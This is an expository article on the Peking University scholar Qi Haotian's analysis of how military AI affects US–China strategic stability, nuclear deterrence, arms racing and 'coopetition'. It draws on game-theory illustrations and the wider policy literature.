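# Qi Haotian on AI, military power and strategic stability

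## Qi Haotian's work and the idea of strategic stability

Qi Haotian (祁昊天) is a Chinese scholar of international security at Peking University in Beijing. He writes in English and Chinese about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the military relationship between China and the United States. He is more interested in how two armed forces that rely on AI will interpret and react to each other, and whether that makes war between them more likely, than in which side AI will help to win.

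### Posts and main texts

Qi took his doctorate at Georgetown University. Peking University listed him as an assistant professor in 2022–23, and he was an associate professor by the middle of 2025. His staff page, Peking University's *Qi Haotian*, lists him as tenured in the Department of National Security Studies, part of the School of International Studies. It gives his research areas as technological change and national security, the intersection of military strategy and technology, conflict management, and social science methods. An older profile, iGCU's *QI Haotian*, adds "quantum social science". He teaches military science and game theory, and he uses game theory in his account of nuclear deterrence.

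China-US Focus' *Commentaries by Qi Haotian* also lists his positions at three institutes. He is secretary general of the Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU) and the second-ranking officer, as deputy director, at the Center for International Security and Peace Studies. He also holds a senior research fellowship at the Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS, unrelated to the London institute with the same initials).

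Qi makes most of his argument about AI in five texts. The earliest came out of workshops that the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, held in winter 2020 for six American and six Chinese experts. The participants then wrote paired essays, which appeared in *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition*, a volume edited by Kim (2021). Qi wrote the Chinese essay on AI, in which he asked how military uses of AI affect stability between the two countries and what they could soon do about it.

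Later that year he expanded the essay into a full article, *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability* (Qi, 2021), which examines what the turn to AI in both armed forces means for stability between them. The article repeats several passages of the essay almost word for word, so it is safer to treat the two as one argument than as two separate pieces of support.

Four years later, in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), Qi (2025) broadened his subject from weapons to AI relations between countries in general. He asked why the mix of competition and cooperation in these relations varies so much from one technology to the next, and proposed a theory of risk to explain it. That same year he co-wrote an article on expert communities, which are networks of specialists whose shared knowledge can influence policy.

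The most recent text is an essay of 12 June 2026, *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, in which Qi (2026) asks how two states that compete over military AI can still manage its dangers together. The essay is also a chapter of a Tsinghua University report, Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The author note in the report's Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), again lists his affiliation as Peking University.

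### What strategic stability means

Strategic stability between rival powers is a Cold War idea with two parts, which Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University, defines in his essay for the volume edited by Kim. Crisis stability exists when neither state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, and arms-race stability exists when neither has an incentive to enter an arms race.

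Both halves depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If state A could destroy all of state B's nuclear weapons in one blow, A would be tempted to do it in a bad enough crisis. B would know this and would be tempted to fire before it lost its weapons, so a war could start even if neither state wanted one.

Now suppose B hides its missiles well enough that some always survive. Call A's gain from striking first G, the harm that B's retaliation would do L, and the chance that the retaliation gets through q. Striking first is attractive to A only if G is greater than q × L. For nuclear weapons, L is so large that A can be deterred even if q is well below one, so a handful of surviving missiles may be enough. B can also wait, because it will still be able to retaliate later. In peacetime, A gains little from building more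 warheads, because they would not prevent the retaliation. Deterrence depends on what the two governments believe q to be, which is one reason a new technology can unsettle them before it works.

Qi makes the case through repeated games. Players who expect to meet many times can keep cooperating because whoever cheats now will suffer for it later, whereas in a game played only once, neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Qi argues that the possibility of a second strike "iterates the game", and that mutual deterrence is the resulting cooperation. The analogy is a little loose, because an attack and a reprisal look more like two moves in one game than the long series of games that the theory describes, and the ordinary argument for deterrence needs only those two moves. Still, it explains why he worries about anything that could make a first strike look final.

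China's own forces show how much strategic stability depends on hiding weapons. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, China kept a very small arsenal long after it acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s. It protected that arsenal through "quantitative ambiguity", not disclosing how many weapons it had so that no attacker could be confident of having destroyed them all. As American detection improved, secrecy about numbers was no longer enough, and China turned to mobile land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles.

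Li concludes that the number of Chinese weapons that would survive an American attack depends on how many mobile missiles China has and how well the United States can find them, and hardly at all on the size of the American arsenal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China had 100 mobile missiles and the United States could locate 90. Ten would survive, whether the United States had 2,000 warheads or 5,000. Even a modest number of interceptors could make a difference against those ten, which is why Chinese experts object more to American missile defence than to American warheads. Li also counts tools for tracking mobile missiles, such as AI-assisted image recognition, among the threats to stability.

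Some American experts do not want strategic stability with China, and Li reports two reasons. The first is that if Washington admits it cannot escape Chinese retaliation, Beijing may feel freer to use conventional force against neighbours such as Japan, a problem known as the stability–instability paradox. The second is that, by these experts' calculation, the United States can limit the damage from Chinese retaliation to a level it could withstand, and so need not accept vulnerability. The Chinese reply, published by Brookings, is that the two countries could have a stable relationship with very unequal forces if Washington accepted China's ability to retaliate as a fact and stopped trying to negate it.

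Chinese and American experts also disagree about which country is undermining strategic stability. Brad Roberts, a former American defence official who wrote the opening essay in Kim, thinks that the two groups nonetheless share the basic concepts. In his account, Chinese experts believe that American actions have undermined stability and Chinese reactions have preserved it, while American experts believe that the relationship used to be stable and that China's build-up is now making it less so.

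### Two Chinese usages, and Qi's

Chinese writers use the term in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense is Li's, in which states have little incentive to launch a nuclear attack or to engage in an arms race. Brookings associates it with technical experts and some military scholars, such as Lu Yin. The broad sense covers relations between states as a whole, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Men Honghua of Tongji University represents this usage, which has more influence among international relations academics and practising diplomats. Roberts adds that Americans have a broad view of their own about the risks of war, but do not usually discuss it as strategic stability.

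The narrow usage works well enough for military AI. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on China–US strategic stability"), 丁 and 江 (2025) divided the dangers they saw in American programmes into dangers to crisis stability and dangers to arms-race stability.

Qi's meaning is harder to pin down, because neither his 2021 article nor his 2026 essay defines strategic stability. When he explains a mechanism, he usually goes back to first and second strikes, as Li would. But he also writes of "military stability" and "operational and strategic stability", which cover conventional forces. The 2026 essay lists strategic stability and nuclear deterrence stability as if they were different things, and says that fake video and news aimed at a rival's public could add to the shocks to strategic stability. His usage is wider than the nuclear definition but much narrower than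 Men's, since he considers only military dangers and not the whole relationship.

In Qi's texts, the term "threats to stability" is loose enough to cover both an autonomous craft that manoeuvres too close to a foreign warship and a sensor network that finds missile submarines. Only the sensor network bears directly on a second strike. The craft could start a crisis, but it would not change either side's ability to retaliate. A remedy for one of these problems may therefore do nothing for the other.

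### Intelligentized warfare

Qi writes about a military change known in Chinese as *zhinenghua zhanzheng*, or intelligentized warfare, which means warfare built around AI. Chinese military thinkers see it as the stage after "informatized" warfare (*xinxihua zhanzheng*), which is built around information networks and itself followed mechanization. American planners do not use the word, but Qi thinks their picture of future war is much the same.

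The stages describe a plan more than a present state. In the 2021 essay, Qi cited a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Ren Guoqiang, for the claim that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had completed mechanization and was working towards informatization. Citing other official reports, he added that robust informatized capabilities were still a long way off. In the article a few months later, he attributed this second point to Ren as well. The PLA was therefore talking about the third stage while it was still in the second. Qi wrote in 2026 that President Xi Jinping had repeatedly called for faster intelligentization, and that the PLA was due to be basically modern by 2035 and world-class by mid-century.

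According to Qi, armed forces hope AI will give them better situational awareness. He takes the concept from the engineer Mica Endsley, who broke it into perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Qi finds three expectations about how AI will improve this awareness, each more ambitious than the one before.

The most modest is faster data processing. Drones and other sensors collect more pictures, sound and text than analysts can review. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses algorithms to interpret drone footage so that analysts can spend their time on judgement. This work was already under way when Qi wrote.

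A bigger hope is for teams of humans and machines, especially where people cannot guide the machines directly. Qi's example is a US Air Force vision in which every fifth-generation fighter flies into heavily defended airspace with drones as wingmen. On-board algorithms would let the drones fly without supervision. In command posts, software would let staff calculate and predict an enemy's intentions and would then help choose targets and plan the mission, so purely human command would decline.

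The third expectation is a wholly new form of warfare. Its supporters hold that conflict is becoming too fast and complex for human biology to keep up with. In their view, the cycle in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts is getting shorter, and single aircraft or ships matter less than the networks that connect them. Such systems would eventually adapt, repair and improve themselves. For this view, Qi cites a 2014 report from an American think tank and four Chinese pieces from 2017, three of them from military newspapers. These sources are good evidence of what excited military writers, but they don't show that anybody had built such systems. Qi doubts much of this view and devotes a large part of the article to reasons why AI may fall short.

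### The two armed forces in 2021

Qi compared the Chinese and American militaries as they stood in 2021. He traced the American effort in AI to the 1980s, when NASA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began to fund work on neural networks. The Pentagon's unclassified budget for AI had grown from $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2021 and supported over 600 active projects. A Joint Artificial Intelligence Center coordinated programmes across the services. The Pentagon was also pursuing Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to share information quickly among all the services and show commanders which forces could best do a given job.

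Qi judged that China was behind in basic algorithm research, software frameworks and making high-end chips. Its advantage was data, which Chinese developers could collect and use with fewer obstacles. A 2017 state plan aimed for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion renminbi by 2020 and a world-leading position by 2030. A policy of "military-civil fusion" was meant to bring civilian resources into defence. The PLA mostly treated AI as a practical aid, for instance in intelligence assessment, logistics and training. Qi also thought that a human-centred outlook still prevailed there over faith in machines, which he attributed to traditional Chinese military thought and Marxism.

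The two wanted much the same kind of drone, one that would work with the rest of the force, fight with less guidance, and withstand cyber and electronic attack.

Qi uses different kinds of evidence for the two countries: a line in a defence budget for the United States, and an industry target, policy documents and press statements for China. He has no figure for what the PLA spent on AI. The comparison supports his claim that both militaries were heading in the same direction, but it is not enough to work out how far apart they were.

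In 2021 Qi left open whether the two efforts amounted to an "AI arms race", which he thought was largely a matter of definition. By June 2026 he had dropped that reservation, writing that the AI race had "clearly become a new driver" of military competition between the two countries.

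## How military AI can cause instability through its strengths and its weaknesses

Qi's central claim in 2021 was that AI can make conflict between China and the United States more likely both when it works and when it fails. A system that can find hidden missiles frightens the country that hides them, while a warning system that mistakes an exercise for an attack could start a war. Better engineering therefore solves only part of the problem, because it reduces the failures but makes the successes more alarming. Qi lists six dangers from AI's strength and three from what he calls its "impotence".

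Qi does see one stabilising use for AI. It can improve war games by simulating many players at once and letting planners vary the weapons, allies and other factors. Leaders who watch a simulated crisis run out of control may be more careful in a real one. But a leader whose side wins most runs with few losses will learn to be less careful, and Qi doesn't discuss that case.

### Fewer rounds to come

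The first danger follows from Qi's view of deterrence as cooperation in a repeated game. He thinks AI could make weapons so precise and efficient that rivals expect fewer future rounds and care less about those rounds, so they have less to lose by cheating now.

Qi gives no numbers, but an illustration with invented ones shows how this would work. Suppose two states choose in every round between restraint and grabbing an advantage. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both grab. A state that grabs while the other holds back gets 5. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that each state shows restraint until the other grabs, and from then on grabs forever. If p is the chance of another round after the present one, then:

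- lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3p + 3p² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − p);
- grabbing now is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + p/(1 − p).

Restraint is at least as good as grabbing only if p is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At p = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and grabbing 14. At p = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and grabbing about 5.7, so cooperation ends even though the payoffs in each round have not changed.

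Deterrence can hold even when there is only one possible attack and reprisal, provided the attacker believes the reprisal will come.

The repeated game is also a poor model of nuclear war. If each side got −95 instead of 1 when both grab, the threshold for p would fall from 0.5 to 0.02. Qi writes that cooperation evolves well when the penalty for defection is "not too devastating", but in this game a heavier penalty makes cooperation easier to sustain. He may mean that a penalty which destroys a player also ends the game.

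Encounters between warships and aircraft fit the idea of repetition better, but it isn't obvious why AI would make them rarer. For nuclear weapons, this first danger depends on whether AI can prevent retaliation, which Qi discusses separately.

### From better sensing to "use it or lose it"

Qi's nuclear argument has four steps:

1. AI makes a state much better at finding and tracking things, through faster analysis, networks of autonomous sensors and automatic target recognition.
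2. A state that can track its rival's nuclear forces can target them.
3. The stronger state is then tempted to strike first, and the weaker one may fear that it must use its weapons or lose them.
4. Either reaction makes nuclear war more likely in a crisis.

The claim about sensing has reasonable support. Ding and Jiang (丁 and 江, 2025), in the Chinese article *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, collect American examples. Researchers at the University of Missouri trained a deep-learning system to find suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images. Stealth drones could also drop sensors near the areas where mobile missiles operate, and software could combine the readings into a picture of their patrols. Americans have the same fear about their own forces. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the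 Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that treats AI-aided submarine hunting as a threat to American missile submarines and proposes mobile land-based missiles as a safeguard.

The step from finding to targeting is harder. An air-defence site mostly stays where it is, but a missile launcher on a truck does not, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the launchers at about the same time. Take again an imaginary force of 100 mobile missiles, and suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.3% per missile. (This treats each missile as a separate gamble. A flaw in China's methods of concealment could expose many at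 once, and a flaw in the American software could miss many at once.)

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles, because the launchers sit in tunnels scattered across mountain ranges. Missile defence might still intercept a few surviving missiles, so this doesn't refute Qi's argument, but AI would have to help the attacker a great deal before a first strike looked safe.

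In 2026 Qi wrote only that the weaker side "could in theory" face a "use it or lose it" dilemma. According to Kristensen and colleagues, China probably keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so it could not fire most of them in a sudden panic, though a long crisis would give it time to put the two together. They also describe an exercise in November 2021 in which a Chinese launch battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The commander skipped the usual evacuation and ordered an immediate launch. This is the behaviour Qi fears, although Kristensen and colleagues don't say whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

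A threatened state also has slower options. Su and colleagues mention building more silos, making missiles more mobile, and adopting a launch-on-warning posture, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. All three make a first strike less attractive, but with launch on warning, a false alarm could start a war.

Qi adds that perceived AI abilities are enough to upset the nuclear balance, even if they aren't real. This is because deterrence rests on beliefs. But in some cases, part of his argument then no longer applies. If Washington knows that its system can't find China's missiles but Beijing thinks it can, Washington has no temptation to strike and only Beijing's fear remains. The point about perception also makes his argument hard to test, because that would require evidence of what leaders believe about the technology. Qi cites two other works for the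 point but offers no such evidence.

### American and Chinese sources of danger

In the 2021 article, the United States is the stronger power that threatens a weaker one's deterrent, and China is the weaker power. Ding and Jiang go further and present American military AI as the main danger and Chinese measures as reactions to it, so their agreement with Qi does little to test the premise. The reactions they list include more mobile long-range missiles, hypersonic missiles, submarine detection, electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons. They also want China to improve its own warning and command systems.

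The premise holds for threats to second-strike forces. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads. Even 1,500, the highest number the Pentagon has projected for 2035, would be less than half the current American stockpile. The United States is much closer than China to being able to attempt a disarming strike.

False alarms, by contrast, depend on each country's own warning system, and China is building a large one. Kristensen and colleagues count about 350 new missile silos and report the Pentagon's view that China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. The Pentagon thinks China is moving to what Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike", the country's version of launch on warning. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, also considers this likely. She warns that under such a posture, China could react to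 an attack that isn't happening or mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one.

Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. They think the silos and drills could just as well serve to disperse or quickly launch missiles in a crisis, without a formal policy of firing on warning. The Pentagon's figure of more than 100 loaded silos would suggest that China was loading missiles into its three new silo fields on a wide scale. Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images for signs of this and found none.

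It is unclear how much AI this involves. In October 2025 Su and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet been "directly associated" with China's early-warning efforts. But there is clearly interest in using it. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes Chinese analysts on using AI to recognise nuclear attacks faster, improve nuclear command and make launchers more autonomous. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA wanted from AI in command, surveillance and targeting, based on thousands of requests it published to suppliers in 2023 and 2024.

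A careful warning system requires two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, to detect an attack before anyone acts on it. An analysis from the Jamestown Foundation finds that Chinese experts' optimism about AI's ability to tell real alarms from false ones could weaken that check. The same analysis considers automated retaliation by China unlikely.

Qi is right about the main source of the threat to retaliation, but some of the danger of a mistaken launch now comes from China's own choices. He could reply that China made those choices because it feared for its deterrent. The timing fits, but Cheng reviews scholars' explanations for the build-up, and they include American missile defence, great-power status, a possible war over Taiwan and the politics around Xi, but not AI.

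### Conventional strikes, cyber operations and lost time

Qi's third danger is that AI blurs the line between conventional and nuclear operations. If AI made conventional weapons accurate enough to destroy nuclear missiles, even in hardened silos, an attacker could disarm its rival without using a nuclear weapon. The rival would have the same reason to fire before it lost its missiles. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones. But China's new silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so silos may not be the most urgent case.

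In a real case from May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, according to Su and colleagues. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Neither country used nuclear weapons. Most of the danger came from the choice of target and the speed of the missile, and AI guidance probably added little.

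Qi worries that defence in cyberspace looks like attack. A state that enters a rival's networks to disrupt a threat may seem to be preparing for war, and he thinks the American doctrines of "persistent engagement" and "defending forward" worsen this confusion. AI adds pressure to act first. If one side's sensors fail in a crisis, its leaders may assume that a missile attack is coming and decide to strike while they still can.

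The fifth danger is that AI could escalate a crisis into war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one, too quickly for diplomats to intervene. Ding and Jiang cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that used AI and other tools to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, whatever software the defender uses. If AI cuts the analysis from ten minutes to one, the leader has nine more minutes to think, and Ding and Jiang recommend better warning systems for this reason. Leaders lose time only if commanders use the speed to act sooner, or fear that the other side will, so the danger comes more from competition between the two sides than from the faster analysis itself.

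Qi's sixth danger is ethical misjudgment. He recalls American special forces in Afghanistan whose mission failed after shepherds spotted them, and he fears that a machine optimizing only for efficiency would recommend killing the civilians in such a case. He doesn't explain how this would make two nuclear powers less stable. A massacre might intensify a war already under way without changing either side's ability to retaliate.

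### When AI fails

Qi also argues that military AI can cause instability through its weaknesses. The first is brittleness. A neural network can fit its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones, a fault known as overfitting. War provides few examples to learn from, and an enemy has good reason to do something new. Qi imagines a system that can't tell a bluff from the start of a massive attack. If it underestimates the threat, deterrence may fail, and if it overreacts, the crisis may escalate.

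Opponents can also fool such systems on purpose. Altered pixels have misled Google's image recognition, and specially designed glasses have defeated face recognition. Qi suggests that a third party could use tricks like these to make two major powers misread each other.

The next weakness is opacity, because officers often can't find out why a network reached its conclusion and so don't know when to trust it. Qi expects their distrust to slow the handling of information and to make the signals that rivals send each other in a crisis less clear. This conflicts with his point about speed, since a commander who distrusts the machine will take longer to act. Both dangers are possible, but probably not in the same headquarters at the same time.

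The last weakness is that machines lack the understanding needed for moral rules to restrain them. A system that learns from past operations learns which ones succeeded, but without human guidance it can't tell which lessons it shouldn't follow. Qi notes that this resembles the ethical danger he lists among AI's strengths. Its link to stability is just as weak.

### Why a person in the loop is only a partial safeguard

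The usual answer to these dangers is to keep a human in the loop, so that the machine can't act until a person approves. Some officers prefer a human on the loop, so that the machine acts unless a person stops it. They argue that certain threats, such as manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, move too fast for prior approval. But Qi points out that even an automated defence against such missiles can contribute to escalation, because its sensors can raise false alarms that are passed up the chain of command.

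In his view, even a human in the loop solves the problem "only partially", because the person sees what the machine has selected. His 2026 essay extends the point to nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The hardest problem, he writes, is not simply one of "controlling the button". States are embedding AI at many points in these systems. Su and colleagues sort the uses into warning, targeting and decision support. A president with sole authority to order a launch might be responding to an alarm from one program, with targets supplied by another and options ranked by a third.

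Outsiders have little information about this. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States and relied partly on technical, media and industry reports because official positions were unclear. Another Chinese researcher, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, shares Qi's concern and warned in April 2025 that AI in nuclear command would raise the risk of escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

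Ding and Jiang explain why people may stop exercising the control they formally have. Commanders in a nuclear crisis would be under great pressure and short of time. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, and to assume that an older system's safety checks still work in a new one. Ding and Jiang cite Lavender, an Israeli system that picked out suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators said they did little more than approve its choices. That evidence comes from many routine decisions, and a leader facing a single decision about nuclear war might well be more sceptical.

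In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. He had grounds for doubt that didn't come from the system, such as his expectation that a real attack would involve far more missiles than it reported. A person in the loop is a much better safeguard when they have independent information and enough time to use it than when every screen draws on the same software.

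Qi's long-term answer is that machines must "really understand human values" rather than follow programmed rules as if they did. He doesn't say how anyone would check whether a machine understands those values.

### Qi's view of AI's limits, five years on

Qi's argument that AI's weaknesses could cause instability rested largely on a low estimate of the technology. In 2021 he wrote that all existing AI was narrow: each system did only the tasks its designers had trained it for. He thought such AI had no room for common sense. He also thought that the current family of algorithms might be "running out of potential" without breakthroughs such as efficient chips and advanced quantum computers, though he granted that militaries had not yet exhausted the uses of those algorithms.

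Qi's claim that AI is narrow no longer holds. By the end of 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, prove open mathematical conjectures, interpret images and work through long tasks without being trained for each one. These models are neural networks, broadly the kind Qi thought might be near their limit, and they run without quantum computers. They also handle much everyday reasoning that he would have called common sense. It is still debatable whether they understand anything in his sense, but his argument about stability depends on what they do.

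AI systems are now brittle in fewer situations, but nuclear crises are still among them. Su and colleagues note that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a system on, and that several studies and war games found that language models could contribute to escalation or even nuclear use. A leading study they cite dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would behave. But the shortage of past crises to learn from will remain even as models improve.

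The concern about opacity has lasted best, and in 2025 Su and colleagues still listed it among the concerns about AI in nuclear command. They cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cyberspace governance, who thinks that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system in an emergency. Neel Nanda works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team turned to a "more pragmatic vision" of the field, built around tasks that it can test on today's models. Such work may make models safer, but a duty officer with only a few minutes would still struggle to find out why a model had raised an alarm.

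AI's moral weakness has changed. Current models can state moral rules and apply them to new cases, which Qi didn't expect of machines without human-like cognition. But nobody can yet confirm whether a model will keep to those rules under the pressures of a war, in large part because models are opaque.

Qi seems to have revised his view. When he explains in the 2026 essay how AI might mislead people, he mentions opaque algorithms and unreliable data, but no longer narrowness or a lack of common sense. The progress since 2021 doesn't weaken his argument overall, because better models increase the dangers he attributes to AI's strengths. Progress also makes human approval less useful as a check, since officers who have seen a system be right a thousand times are unlikely to question it the next time.

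## Why China and the United States both compete and cooperate over military AI

The dangers Qi described in 2021 threaten both countries, so both have a reason to cooperate. But each also wants the military advantages that create many of those dangers. In his 2026 essay, Qi calls the result "coopetition", meaning simultaneous competition and cooperation. A year earlier, in Peking University's *The Journal of International Studies*, he had offered a theory to explain when states cooperate over a use of AI and when they race.

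Qi thinks it is too simple to place AI relations on a single line between competition and cooperation, as most accounts do, because China and the United States compete over chips and also agree on a rule for nuclear weapons. He notes that relations between friendly governments are mixed too, since the United States has had disputes with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea over chips and the machines that make them.

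### Two properties of risk

Qi's theory replaces the line with two variables. The first, *risk level*, is how severe the harm from an AI application could be. It is higher in weapons, power grids and medical diagnosis than in stock control or music recommendations. Qi excludes the probability of harm from risk level because it would partly overlap with the second variable.

*Risk identifiability* is the likelihood that someone can recognise a particular risk. Tests and audits often reveal a coding error, a data leak or a hardware fault early in a system's life. Other risks emerge only when a system enters a new environment, interacts with other systems or has been in use for years. Qi's examples of systems with such risks include complex military applications and decision-support software.

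Identifiability pushes a relationship towards cooperation or away from it. Two governments that can both see a danger have a common threat to work against, even if they distrust each other. When the danger is obscure, each is more likely to suspect the other's intentions or doubt its ability to keep control. Risk level affects how strong the push is. Together, the two variables give four types of relationship:

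| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to identify** | Joint regulation | Joint development |
| **Hard to identify** | Racing and confrontation | Cautious separation |

Qi calls joint regulation "negative" cooperation because the states want to prevent accidents and misjudgments, not build something together. His civilian example of joint regulation is the EU-Japan agreement on moving personal data across borders. For joint development, he cites a Chinese-German digital factory project. Cautious separation describes how states handle AI's demand for electricity. Each country mostly deals with the problem alone because it doesn't directly threaten national security.

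### Nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and cyber operations

Military AI is generally high-risk, so in Qi's theory the outcome depends on identifiability. He puts nuclear weapons under joint regulation. His main evidence is the meeting between Xi and President Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed developing military AI prudently and responsibly. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made the nuclear statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). (Qi's 2026 essay misdates it to December 2024.)

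Qi places AI-enabled cyber operations and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, in the category of racing and confrontation. He worries that such systems could produce false outputs, leak data, or escape control and start a conflict that then escalates. These risks are hard to identify in advance, but he thinks great powers are tempted to race anyway.

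The evidence Qi gives for racing in 2025 is all about American actions. It includes Pentagon programmes such as Replicator, which was meant to combine AI, networks and unmanned platforms, as well as export controls and Washington's reaction to the cheap, powerful model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. China appears as the target of American competition and hardly as a competitor. In the more balanced 2026 essay, Qi writes that neither side is willing to appear weak in military AI.

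### When states judge the danger differently

Qi considers identifiability fairly objective, but he thinks governments can disagree about risk level. This produces two asymmetries.

When a risk is easy to identify, a government that thinks it is mild will want to cooperate, while one that thinks it is severe will take precautions, which makes common rules harder to write. Qi's example is data security, which the EU and China treat as a more serious risk than the United States does. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. A replacement came only after Washington strengthened its protections.

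When a risk is hard to identify, the same kind of disagreement leads governments to take unequal safety measures, which raises the chance of friction. On this point, Qi compares American and Russian views of autonomous weapons. The United States emphasises keeping the weapons controllable in complex battles. Russia sees them as a "game changer", wants states to decide for themselves how to develop and use them, and has resisted restrictions in United Nations talks.

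That case shows a difference in policy, but Qi doesn't show that different judgments of risk caused it. Russia may believe autonomous weapons are very dangerous and still want them. Qi also gives no example of a clash that resulted from the difference.

Relationships can also change from one type to another. Better technology and more data may make an obscure risk easier to identify, so states that were racing each other begin to regulate together. New capabilities can have the opposite effect by making a seemingly safe field dangerous or giving governments something new to disagree about.

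### Competition at three levels

In the 2026 essay, Qi sorts military AI by level of war. At the tactical level, both countries want faster intelligence processing, more autonomous drones and less delay between seeing a target and firing at it. He considers this one of the most direct and intense areas of competition. The applications are relatively limited in scope, though an incident could still spread.

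At the operational level, which covers whole theatres of war, both countries want AI to speed up joint command. Qi fears that a battle at this speed could exceed commanders' control or even "seduce" them, quickly turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

AI's effects are deepest at the strategic level, where it could threaten second-strike forces or mislead leaders in a crisis. The version of the essay in the report by Xiao and colleagues adds a call for principles such as no first use of nuclear weapons to keep deterrence stable.

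Qi's explanation of coopetition at this level is simpler than his 2025 theory. The two countries compete because both see AI as a source of strategic advantage, and they have a basis for cooperation because both fear the consequences of losing control. One application can therefore produce both motives at once. The 2025 table cannot easily show this because it gives each combination of risks a single type of relationship.

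### "Win the race but lose security"

Qi describes the arms race as a spiral. Each country invests more because it fears falling behind, and the other sees the new deployments as pressure and responds with at least as much effort. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security" because better weapons may leave even the leader more exposed to accidents and escalation.

The race between China and the United States over military AI resembles a security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and others arm in response because they can't be sure its aims are defensive. Everyone ends up less safe, even though nobody wanted to attack. Qi thinks this race is worse because both countries hope to use the technology to change the status quo in their favour, not just preserve it.

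An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. Each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, while a state that holds back alone gets 1. If they mainly want safety, racing alone might be worth 3, which is less than mutual restraint. Let r be the chance that the other state shows restraint. Then:

- restraint is worth 4r + (1 − r), which comes to 1 + 3r;
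- racing is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), which comes to 2 + r.

Restraint is better if r is above 0.5, so reassurance can stop the race. But if both states want an advantage, racing alone might be worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3r, which is always 1 more than restraint. Both states will therefore race however much they trust each other, and each will get 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both showed restraint. To prevent this, cheating would have to carry a penalty, such as the loss of future cooperation in a repeated game.

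Qi is right that such a race would be worse than an ordinary security dilemma. It would also be harder to stop with the dialogue he recommends, since reassurance alone wouldn't change either side's best choice. He partly accepts this when he writes that recognising common risks is not enough to end the cycle of suspicion.

His slogan is also hard to reconcile with his claim about motives. If the winner really loses security, a government that cares mainly about security shouldn't want to win. Either the two governments misjudge what victory would bring, or they want other things enough to accept the danger. Talks could correct a misjudgment, but they would do much less to reduce a real desire for advantage.

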